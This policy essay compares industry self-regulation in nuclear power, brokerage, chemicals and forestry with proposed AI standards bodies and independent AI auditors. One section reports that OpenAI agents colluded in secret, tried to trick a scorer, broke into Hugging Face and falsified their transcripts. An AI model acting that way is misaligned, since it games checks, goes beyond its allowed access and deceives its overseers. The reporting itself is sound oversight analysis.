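The companies insure their reactors through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer they own. It takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a bad rating can also cost a company money. It requires the companies to belong to INPO, so a company that left over a bad rating would have trouble insuring its plant.

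INPO has a public regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, stations inspectors at every plant and can order a shutdown. Rees shows how much this backing matters with Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, whose managers INPO criticised for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and closed the plant. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left.

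Safety improved a great deal after 1979. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, and by around 2000 it had none in a year. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because every operator joined and there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also became stricter, and changes in electricity markets made it more expensive to leave a reactor idle.

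But both INPO and the NRC missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

INPO argues that secrecy makes people more candid. The NRC can see INPO's reports, but in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the agency to withhold them from a campaign group. The public therefore has to trust INPO and the NRC to read the evidence properly.

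### Brokers and FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, nonprofit self-regulatory organisation that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Its members fund it, and it makes and enforces rules for them. Almost any firm that trades securities for the public must join. FINRA was formed in 2007, but its main predecessor registered with the SEC in 1939 under a law that let brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision.

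Firms pay fees based on their revenue, the number of brokers they employ and the trades they make. FINRA has so many members that it can risk offending any one of them, and a firm cannot stop paying without leaving the business. FINRA examines every firm at least once every four years, and riskier ones more often. Its examiners check, among other things, whether a firm keeps customers' money separate from its own and whether its brokers recommend suitable investments. They can demand records and testimony, and FINRA can bar a broker who refuses to cooperate.

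FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm. Its largest fine was the $57 million it imposed on the trading app Robinhood in 2021 for misleading customers and for system failures, among other things. A firm can appeal to a committee within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also reviews FINRA's rules and inspects its work.

Despite these powers, FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage and missed the largest known Ponzi scheme, which came to light in 2008. The fraud was in Madoff's investment advice business, mostly outside FINRA's authority, but a committee of FINRA's board concluded that its examiners had missed opportunities to discover it. A second overseer adds little protection if both accept the same false documents. The SEC also missed the fraud, despite repeated warnings from an outside analyst.

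In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied more ordinary wrongdoing among about 1.2 million advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of the advisers caught in a given year lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. FINRA could have barred more of them. But the study was possible only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records, which customers can also check.

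### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and the American industry's trade association adopted it in 1988 as a condition of membership. Members promised to follow six codes on subjects such as pollution prevention and plant safety, and they reported their own progress to the association. During the 1990s the programme required no outside audit, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

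Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme made members cleaner. They could do this because federal law requires factories to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belong to the association. They followed about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each one's emissions by toxicity. They then judged whether it was relatively clean or dirty by comparing the result with their estimate for a typical facility of the same size and line of business.

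Members of the programme were dirtier than non-members on average, and they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that companies joined to improve their reputations and then did little because nobody would punish them. However, companies that found it unusually hard to cut pollution may have been more likely to join, in which case the programme did not cause their slow progress.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) addressed that problem in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 1,759 plants owned by 910 firms from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, a statistical method that tries to separate the effect of joining from the effect of being the kind of firm that joins. They estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting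 pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing between three and four years of progress.

The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents. In a companion paper, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. The contrast makes sense if companies acted in their own interest. An explosion destroys equipment, injures staff and makes the news, while slightly higher emissions cost a company little and attract little notice.

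The Responsible Care programme may also have protected the chemical industry's reputation more than the environment. Michael Barnett and Andrew King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, but less so once Responsible Care existed. The programme apparently reassured investors while its members were lagging on pollution. The American association changed its rules in 2002 to require outside certification, so both pollution studies describe the older, weaker version.

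### Why a shared reputation is not enough

| | Nuclear operators (INPO) | Brokers (FINRA) | Chemical companies (Responsible Care before 2002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one member's failure hurt the others? | Yes, severely | To some extent | Yes after a disaster, hardly at all for routine pollution |
| What can the body do to a bad member? | Embarrass its chief executive and raise its insurance costs | Fine, suspend or expel it | Very little in practice |
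| Which public regulator can step in? | The NRC, which can close a plant | The SEC, which reviews rules and penalties | The Environmental Protection Agency, which enforced pollution law but not the codes |
| Can outsiders check the results? | Mostly not | Partly, through public disciplinary records | Partly, through federal emissions data |

Companies that share a reputation have a reason to care about one another's safety, but also to let the others pay for it. Suppose six companies could each buy a safety measure for $10 million a year. Each measure reduces the industry's expected losses by $30 million, split equally among the six, so a company gets back only $5 million from its own spending. If all six buy the measure, each spends $10 million and gains $30 million. But any one of them could drop out, save $10 million and lose only $5 million.

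A penalty of more than $5 million would remove that temptation. The other five companies have a reason to impose one, since a member that drops out costs them a combined $25 million. These figures are invented, but they show why the nuclear industry backed its peer reviews with insurance costs and why good intentions were not enough in the chemical industry. In case a member refuses to pay the penalty, the body must also be able to withhold something the member cannot do without, such as insurance or a licence.

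It also helps if the body does not lobby for its members. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies create a safety institute like INPO, separate from the industry's lobbying group. The companies instead set up their safety centre inside the lobbying group. Responsible Care had the same weakness, because the association that ran it also lobbied for the companies in Washington.

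### The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical papers on subjects such as how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, and it helped create a fund for safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses and threats they find.

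The Forum does not audit its members or certify their models. It cannot fine them, and it does not publish ratings of how well they keep their promises. It helps engineers compare methods, but a member that ignores its advice may lose the other members' good opinion and nothing else.

### The Hassabis proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA. The US government would oversee the body, AI companies would provide most of its money, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview with Axios, Hassabis called for a more "systematic" approach to regulation (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

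It would work in stages:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. A model that passes the threshold counts as "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether it is open or closed. Other models are exempt.
2. Developers of frontier models voluntarily submit them up to 30 days before release. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests for hacking, biological threats and other dangers, including signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards.
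3. Once the tests prove reliable, passing them becomes compulsory for any frontier model on the US market.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The companies would help write the tests at first, but Hassabis wants the body to develop its own secret tests later. The tests would change perhaps every quarter. The body would also encourage outside auditors to help with the assessments.

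In the three-level scheme, this is mostly a model audit. Hassabis would encourage companies to vet key staff, protect their systems and spend enough on safety research, but he doesn't describe any inspection to check that they do. An INPO team spends most of its visit watching people work, because even a well-designed reactor is dangerous with a careless crew. A body that tested only models would miss similar carelessness among an AI company's staff.

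### The administration's version

The White House was already considering something similar. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft a plan for an independent regulator that would answer to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan in July.

Companies had been complaining that the government was acting case by case. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to switch off two models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. A standing body with known rules would make such decisions more predictable. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised Hassabis's proposal.

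The draft left open who would pay for the regulator, what it would test and what the SEC would do. The SEC can tell whether FINRA is doing its job because it knows how brokers cheat their customers. It has no comparable knowledge of AI models, so it would have difficulty overseeing the new regulator and would need advice from technical staff elsewhere in government.

The plan failed before the end of the summer. A draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), and Jensen Huang of Nvidia also objected publicly. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves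 before the government did anything more.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were in discussions before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

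*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 24 September 2026) reported that the companies planned to go ahead with the group without government oversight. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December, they had not announced a launch.

The fullest account of the plan is in Chinese. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four tasks for SAFA:

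- support tests by outsiders before a model's release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises
- certify independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted it to add to the tests done by the Commerce Department's centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), which they thought had too few resources. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, although SAFA might cover them later if their models became capable enough.

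Certifying auditors would fill a gap in the White House accord, which does not define their qualifications. Desai wants the companies that signed the accord to agree on minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the auditors' work, at a cost that smaller developers can afford. SAFA could supply all of that, but it would then decide who may audit the companies that fund it.

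Before 2002, American accountants had a comparable system in which the profession policed itself and the big firms reviewed the quality of one another's work. Around the time of Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen and gave it a clean report. Congress responded by giving the inspections to the PCAOB, which the profession does not control.

People under discussion for SAFA's leading posts include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. These candidates would bring knowledge and standing, but some would need to recuse themselves from certain decisions. Barnes, for example, could not fairly help decide whether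 METR qualifies as an auditor.

### Would AI companies police one another?

Nuclear operators shared a fate because the public blamed all of them for one company's accident. AI companies are partly in that position. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July, people called for controls on the whole industry. All six companies that signed the accord in September accepted new duties, though only some had reported incidents. But Duball also notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the class-action lawsuit over the break-in is against OpenAI alone.

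Competition is a larger difference between the nuclear and AI industries. In 1979 most American nuclear operators were regional monopolies, so an engineer from one company could help a plant in another state without their employer losing customers. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers. A developer that shows its safety methods to a rival's engineers may give away valuable knowledge, and one that catches a rival in an unsafe practice may hope to win that rival's customers. INPO-style peer review would therefore probably need permanent staff who do not return to a competitor after a review.

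Some companies that could damage the industry's reputation may never join its auditing body. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivals more expensive American systems. If someone used such a model to cause a disaster, the public might blame AI companies in general, but an American industry body could do nothing to the developer.

### Who writes the rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the large American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs limits but objects to the biggest companies choosing them. For example, a leading developer could support a testing rule that costs each company $50 million a year, which is a small expense for Google but could keep a new competitor out of the market.

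Hassabis's plan partly addresses this by exempting start-ups and universities with less capable models and giving open-source developers seats on the board. But the exemption would end once a small company built a model good enough to compete with the leading companies, which is when those companies would most want to slow it down.

To limit industry influence, FINRA has more public members than industry members on its board. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that this safeguard may not last, because public members can develop conflicts of interest. The paper, two of whose three authors held senior AI posts in government agencies, proposes that only money from outside the industry pay for the people who define "safe", while AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment.

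ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) goes further by proposing that a government regulator set the standards, with advice from industry and independent researchers. The regulator could raise the standards but never lower them.

Separating the funds would make it harder to buy a lenient definition of safety. Whether a company can stop paying may matter even more. The businesses that fund the PCAOB and FINRA cannot stop, but if three companies each voluntarily provided a third of SAFA's budget, one could seriously damage it by leaving after a bad result. A binding contract to pay for several years or a large initial endowment would reduce that risk.

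### What happens to a member that fails

None of the reports on SAFA describes any penalties. Judging by the evidence from the chemical industry, this is the plan's most serious weakness. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem.

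A private body can still put pressure on companies without a law. SAFA could publish the names of companies that refuse an audit, or withdraw its approval from a lenient auditor. Insurers could charge more for a developer with a poor assessment, as the nuclear industry's insurer does, and large customers could refuse to buy from it. Investors may also care, because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. All of these pressures depend on outsiders learning the result. INPO can keep its ratings confidential because the NRC and the insurer both see them, but no regulator would back SAFA.

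Publishing everything would not be safe either. According to the Council on Foreign Relations paper, FINRA's findings are never themselves national security secrets, but some of an AI testing body's soon would be. With early access to every leading developer's models, the body would also become a major target for foreign spies. SAFA could publish whether a company passed and what the auditors examined, and send the details of a dangerous ability only to the developer and the government.

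### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree on common rules can break US antitrust law, even when the rules concern safety. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical piping recruited new members to a fire safety association to vote down a proposal to approve plastic piping. The Supreme Court refused to protect them from an antitrust suit. An agreement among AI companies to delay their models would be riskier, because it would directly restrict what customers can buy.

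In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would create a narrow exemption from these rules for AI developers that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). The exemption would help with the kind of work the Frontier Model Forum already does, but an agreed slowdown goes well beyond that work.

Ordinary standards carry less antitrust risk. Courts usually weigh a safety standard's benefits against its harm to competition, and a 2004 law limits the damages owed by standards organisations that register their work with the government. SAFA could lower the risk by opening its meetings to smaller developers and giving reasons for its decisions. Government supervision would offer stronger protection. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed brokers to fix their commissions jointly because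 the SEC had the power to review the rates. The companies gave up that kind of protection, at least for now, by proceeding without the government.

### How much power a private body may hold

Government backing brings a constitutional problem, because US courts have long been suspicious of laws that let private companies regulate their competitors. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed the larger coal producers to set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which producers only proposed prices and a federal commission made the final decision.

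FINRA faces the same limit. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because expulsion would immediately put the firm out of business. An AI standards body that could keep a model off the market on its own authority would face a similar challenge.

Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, examines whether a FINRA for AI could survive constitutional challenges (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). He takes seriously the argument for private experts, which is that the government has less expertise than the developers and moves too slowly for AI, and that other countries may accept an independent body more readily than a purely American agency. But he considers this argument incomplete, because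 self-regulation has failed in recurring ways and its supporters may underestimate the constitutional barriers.

SAFA as the companies now plan it would largely avoid the constitutional problem because a developer could decline to join, but Hassabis's compulsory stage would not avoid it. In the safest design, the private body would test a model and recommend a decision, but only a federal agency could order a release blocked. The agency would need to decide within days and understand the evidence well enough to disagree with the body's experts. That requires technical staff the government has struggled to hire, and this shortage is one of the main reasons for turning to a private body.

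## Are nonprofit auditors more independent?

A nonprofit has no owners who can take its profits, so people often expect it to judge a company more honestly than a commercial firm would. Mökander and colleagues described nonprofit AI auditors as funded by grants and donations, and gave the Rainforest Alliance's forestry audits as their example. But in forestry, the audited company pays for the audit, even when the auditor is a nonprofit. Some nonprofits that now examine AI models fit the description better, but they depend on AI developers in other ways.

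### How a forest company gets its certificate

In 1992 governments at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro failed to agree on a binding treaty to protect forests. The next year, environmental groups, timber traders and community organisations founded a nonprofit, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), hoping that buyers would favour wood from well-managed forests if they could recognise it. FSC members vote in three chambers, for environmental, social and economic interests. Each chamber has a third of the votes, so timber companies cannot outvote everyone else.

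Several organisations share the work of certification:

1. The FSC writes the standard. Its ten principles cover subjects such as obeying the law, workers' conditions, the rights of Indigenous peoples and the protection of especially valuable forest.
2. Assurance Services International, an accreditation body that the FSC set up, checks the certifiers. It visits their offices, watches some of their audits and can suspend them.
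3. The forest company chooses an accredited certifier and pays it. The auditors read the company's management plan, inspect a sample of sites, and interview workers and people who live nearby.
4. The certifier decides whether to issue a certificate, which lasts five years, and publishes a summary of its findings. It returns at least once a year. A certified company usually has three months to correct a major fault and a year to correct a minor one.

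Sawmills, printers and other businesses along the supply chain need a separate certificate to show that they keep certified wood apart from other wood.

Under this division of labour, a certifier cannot lower the written standard to please a client, but it can still interpret the standard leniently, and a forest company can change certifiers much as a listed company can change accountants. The FSC has a milder conflict of interest, because most of its income comes from certificate holders' annual fees, and some holders would leave if it made the standard much stricter.

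### The Rainforest Alliance's part

The Rainforest Alliance started SmartWood, the first programme to certify forests, in 1989. SmartWood certified teak plantations in Java the next year. The Alliance then helped to found the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), and SmartWood became one of its accredited certifiers. Donors supported much of the Alliance's other work, but forest companies paid for their own audits.

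Those companies could also take legal action against their auditors, and nonprofit status gave the auditors no special protection. In 2014 the Canadian company Resolute Forest Products went to court to stop the Rainforest Alliance from publishing critical audits of two forests in Ontario.

The Rainforest Alliance stopped auditing forests in October 2018, nearly five years before Mökander and colleagues used it as their example. It transferred its certification work to NEPCon, a Danish nonprofit now called Preferred by Nature. It now owns a standard for farms that grow coffee, cocoa, tea and other crops. Outside certifiers audit the farms, and companies that buy the crops pay the Alliance a royalty.

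Grants and donations have paid for campaigns, research and early work on standards, while fees have paid for audits. A forest certifier funded by donations would have to raise more money every time another company wanted a certificate. Fee income grows with demand, which helps explain how the Forest Stewardship Council's system came to cover well over 100 million hectares.

### Do certified forests do better?

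The best evidence that certification protects wildlife comes from a 2024 study in *Nature* by Joeri Zwerts and colleagues, which compared seven FSC-certified logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with seven similar uncertified ones nearby, matched in pairs. Automatic cameras took 1.3 million photographs of 55 mammal species.

The cameras recorded mammals more often in the certified concessions. The difference was greatest for species weighing more than 10 kilograms, which hunters prefer, and the very largest animals appeared more than twice as often. Uncertified concessions had proportionally more rodents and other small species. Hunting probably explains the difference. Logging roads let hunters reach remote forest, and certified companies have to control hunting, for example by closing old roads, searching vehicles and supplying workers with other meat.

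The study was observational. Companies that volunteer for certification may already have been better run, and the researchers had no counts from before certification. But the pattern fits the rules closely, because the animals that hunters want most did best.

Allen Blackman and colleagues (2018) looked for such a benefit in Mexico and could not detect any effect of certification on deforestation. They used satellite data from 2001 to 2012 to compare how clearing changed in certified forests with how it changed in similar uncertified ones. If annual clearing fell from 1% to 0.8% in both groups, for instance, they would not attribute the fall to certification.

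The two results are compatible. FSC rules mainly concern how a company logs, and a company that wants to harvest the same forest again has little reason to clear it. In Mexico, legal loggers also needed a government permit and a management plan with or without a certificate, so certification may have added little. Certification seems more likely to help where it requires something the company would not otherwise do.

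Journalists have found many certified companies that broke the law. In *Deforestation Inc.* (2023), the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and its partners examined court files, inspection records and other documents from dozens of countries. They counted more than 340 certified companies that communities, environmental groups or government agencies had accused of environmental crimes or other wrongdoing since 1998. About 50 of them held a certificate when an agency fined them or a court convicted them. The count covers several labels besides the FSC's, and it is not a failure rate, since many thousands of companies hold certificates.

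Outsiders have sometimes exposed what certifiers missed. In 2017 the Forest Stewardship Council cut its ties with Holzindustrie Schweighofer, an Austrian timber company, over illegal wood from Romania. The case began with complaints from environmental groups, one of which had secretly filmed the company's buyers. Certifiers visit by appointment and see a sample of sites over a few days, while campaign groups can follow timber trucks. Unlike certifiers, the campaigners also didn't depend on the company for fees.

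None of this evidence compares nonprofit certifiers with commercial ones, so it can't show that nonprofits are stricter. It does suggest that schemes where companies pay for their own audits can still improve conduct when the rules are specific and a second body supervises the auditors.

### Four organisations that examine AI

METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, does not accept payment from developers for independent assessments, though it does accept free use of their models. It started as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation in California, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised funding commitments of around $71 million in six months, about seven times the yearly budget of the US government's testing centre.

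METR has not always wanted to be called an auditor, and much of its work is research into what AI systems can do. But it has more access to the leading companies than almost any other outsider. For its first Frontier Risk Report, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information, such as how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge.

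Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory led by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Some of its work needs little help from developers. In an August 2026 study, for example, it gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be.

Apollo Research, a London organisation known for testing whether models deceive their users, began in 2023 under a charity's sponsorship. It later became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It can therefore take investment and sell services, and it shares some of the incentives of other private auditors.

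The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on how audits should be done but does not carry them out. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 with $7.5 million from donors.

| Organisation | Legal form | Main source of money | Can it charge developers? | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donations | Its own policy rules out payment for independent assessments | Internal models, documents and staff, by invitation |
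| Transluce | Nonprofit | Donations and grants | The law allows it | Queries, in the August 2026 study |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Investment, grants and sales | Yes | Unreleased models, by invitation |
| AVERI | Nonprofit | Donations | It has no audits to sell | Little needed for research on standards |

METR's refusal of payment matters more than its legal form. SmartWood was part of a nonprofit and still depended on its clients' fees.

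### Inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. Agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, tried to trick the automated scorer, and then broke into Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the first visit, in late July, was meant to last two days. The investigators then asked how OpenAI had put together the data and pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total.

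They received a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw written reasoning, which developers rarely show to anyone. From these, they established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack. They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they checked, agents had falsified parts by making one command look like another. Nobody could have learned this by sending queries to a finished model.

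The investigation also had important limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered. It excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal inquiry and its planned fixes. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents had done, but had no mandate to judge whether managers had ignored warnings or whether the fixes would work. The three investigators also had too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable".

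OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30, so METR paraphrased others. METR had secured the right to describe the scope and terms, and to tell readers if important information was missing. It stated that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those marked in the text.

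In October, METR published another review, this time of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. METR tested the system for three weeks and found new weaknesses.

### Anthropic's offer to outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of more capable models. As a first step, he proposed that every frontier developer let independent evaluators work inside the company to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic's risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) singled out this line as the most telling in the essay.

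Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately, whatever its competitors did. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), the evaluators would stay permanently, have the same access as the company's own risk teams, and publish without its editorial control. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

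A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. It listed expertise and independence among the qualities Anthropic looks for in evaluators, and ruled out those who own shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and workspace. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the French technology journalist Boero (2026) stressed that the company could not veto the evaluators' conclusions.

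Anthropic is also using a commercial evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Accenture will test models and their safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's Claude models. It therefore has commercial reasons to want Claude to succeed, which METR does not. But $1 billion would pay for far more evaluators than METR's donors could.

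### What redaction removed

Critics objected to the redaction rights as soon as Amodei proposed them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company that reserves such a right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety" (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expected the company to decide what to remove on political and commercial grounds.

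METR's work at Anthropic was an early test. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there between August and October. They held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

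This was awkward for Anthropic, whose head was asking everyone to slow down, and ABC News noted the contrast in its headline, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

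Anthropic let METR publish both conclusions but removed much of the reasoning behind the first. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the details could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

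An earlier review had different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on only one internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication.

| METR's work in 2026 | What it could see | Developer's power over the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI, August) | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files | To redact non-public information | OpenAI limited direct quotations; METR marked important redactions |
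| Misalignment review (Anthropic, October) | One internal report | To redact or veto | Anthropic did neither |
| Pace of AI progress (Anthropic, November) | Internal data and about 15 interviews | To redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

Anthropic had more power over the misalignment review but removed nothing from it. An evaluator with better access sees more confidential information, so the developer has more to redact. A promise that evaluators may publish therefore means less than it seems to, unless someone else can see the unredacted version.

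Edwards's prediction was partly right, since Anthropic said it made the redactions for competitive reasons. They may also be justified on safety grounds, because publishing a faster way to train models could intensify the race that Amodei wants to slow. Readers cannot tell how much of the removed material deserved protection. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, who could then check both the evaluator's reasoning and the redactions.

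### Dependence on donors

Nonprofit evaluators get their income from donors instead of clients, which removes the most direct reason to be lenient. But donors have interests of their own. One of AVERI's funders, the AI Underwriting Company, is the startup behind the AIUC-1 certificate and stands to gain if audits become common. Another, Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

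Such a donor probably has more influence over the choice of subjects than over the wording of a particular finding. People who give to METR tend to worry about catastrophes and loss of control over AI. An organisation that depended on them would have trouble paying for a long study of biased hiring software, even if that software affected more people today.

Donations can also stop, so a nonprofit has to persuade its donors again every few years, whereas auditors under the Gujarat scheme received a fixed fee for every plant they visited. That may tempt the nonprofit to choose dramatic subjects or make its results sound more alarming than they are. Donors who fear AI would be less likely to object to an exaggerated warning than to false reassurance, so the audits could be biased against the developer. Having donors with different views would help, as would publishing their names and how much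 they gave.

### Dependence on the developer's permission

METR could refuse OpenAI's money but still needed its transcripts, computers and staff time. The investigators used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI let them run unusually large volumes of analysis. Such credits are less corrupting than a fee because they cannot pay a salary, but a developer could still hamper an investigation by granting fewer credits.

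The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They acknowledged in a footnote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting and redaction, but stood by their substantive conclusions. An evaluator with no fee at stake can therefore still have something to lose by being strict.

METR has nevertheless criticised companies that give it access. In May 2026 it reviewed what an earlier Anthropic report said about AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey (METR, 2026). Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much greater access. This single case counts against the idea that METR has to flatter companies to be invited back, but it cannot show how a developer would respond to a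 finding that threatened a major product.

Developers also have good reasons to be careful about which auditors they give access to. In 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public AI models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A small nonprofit that holds several rival developers' secrets is an attractive target, and it may have less to spend on security than any of them.

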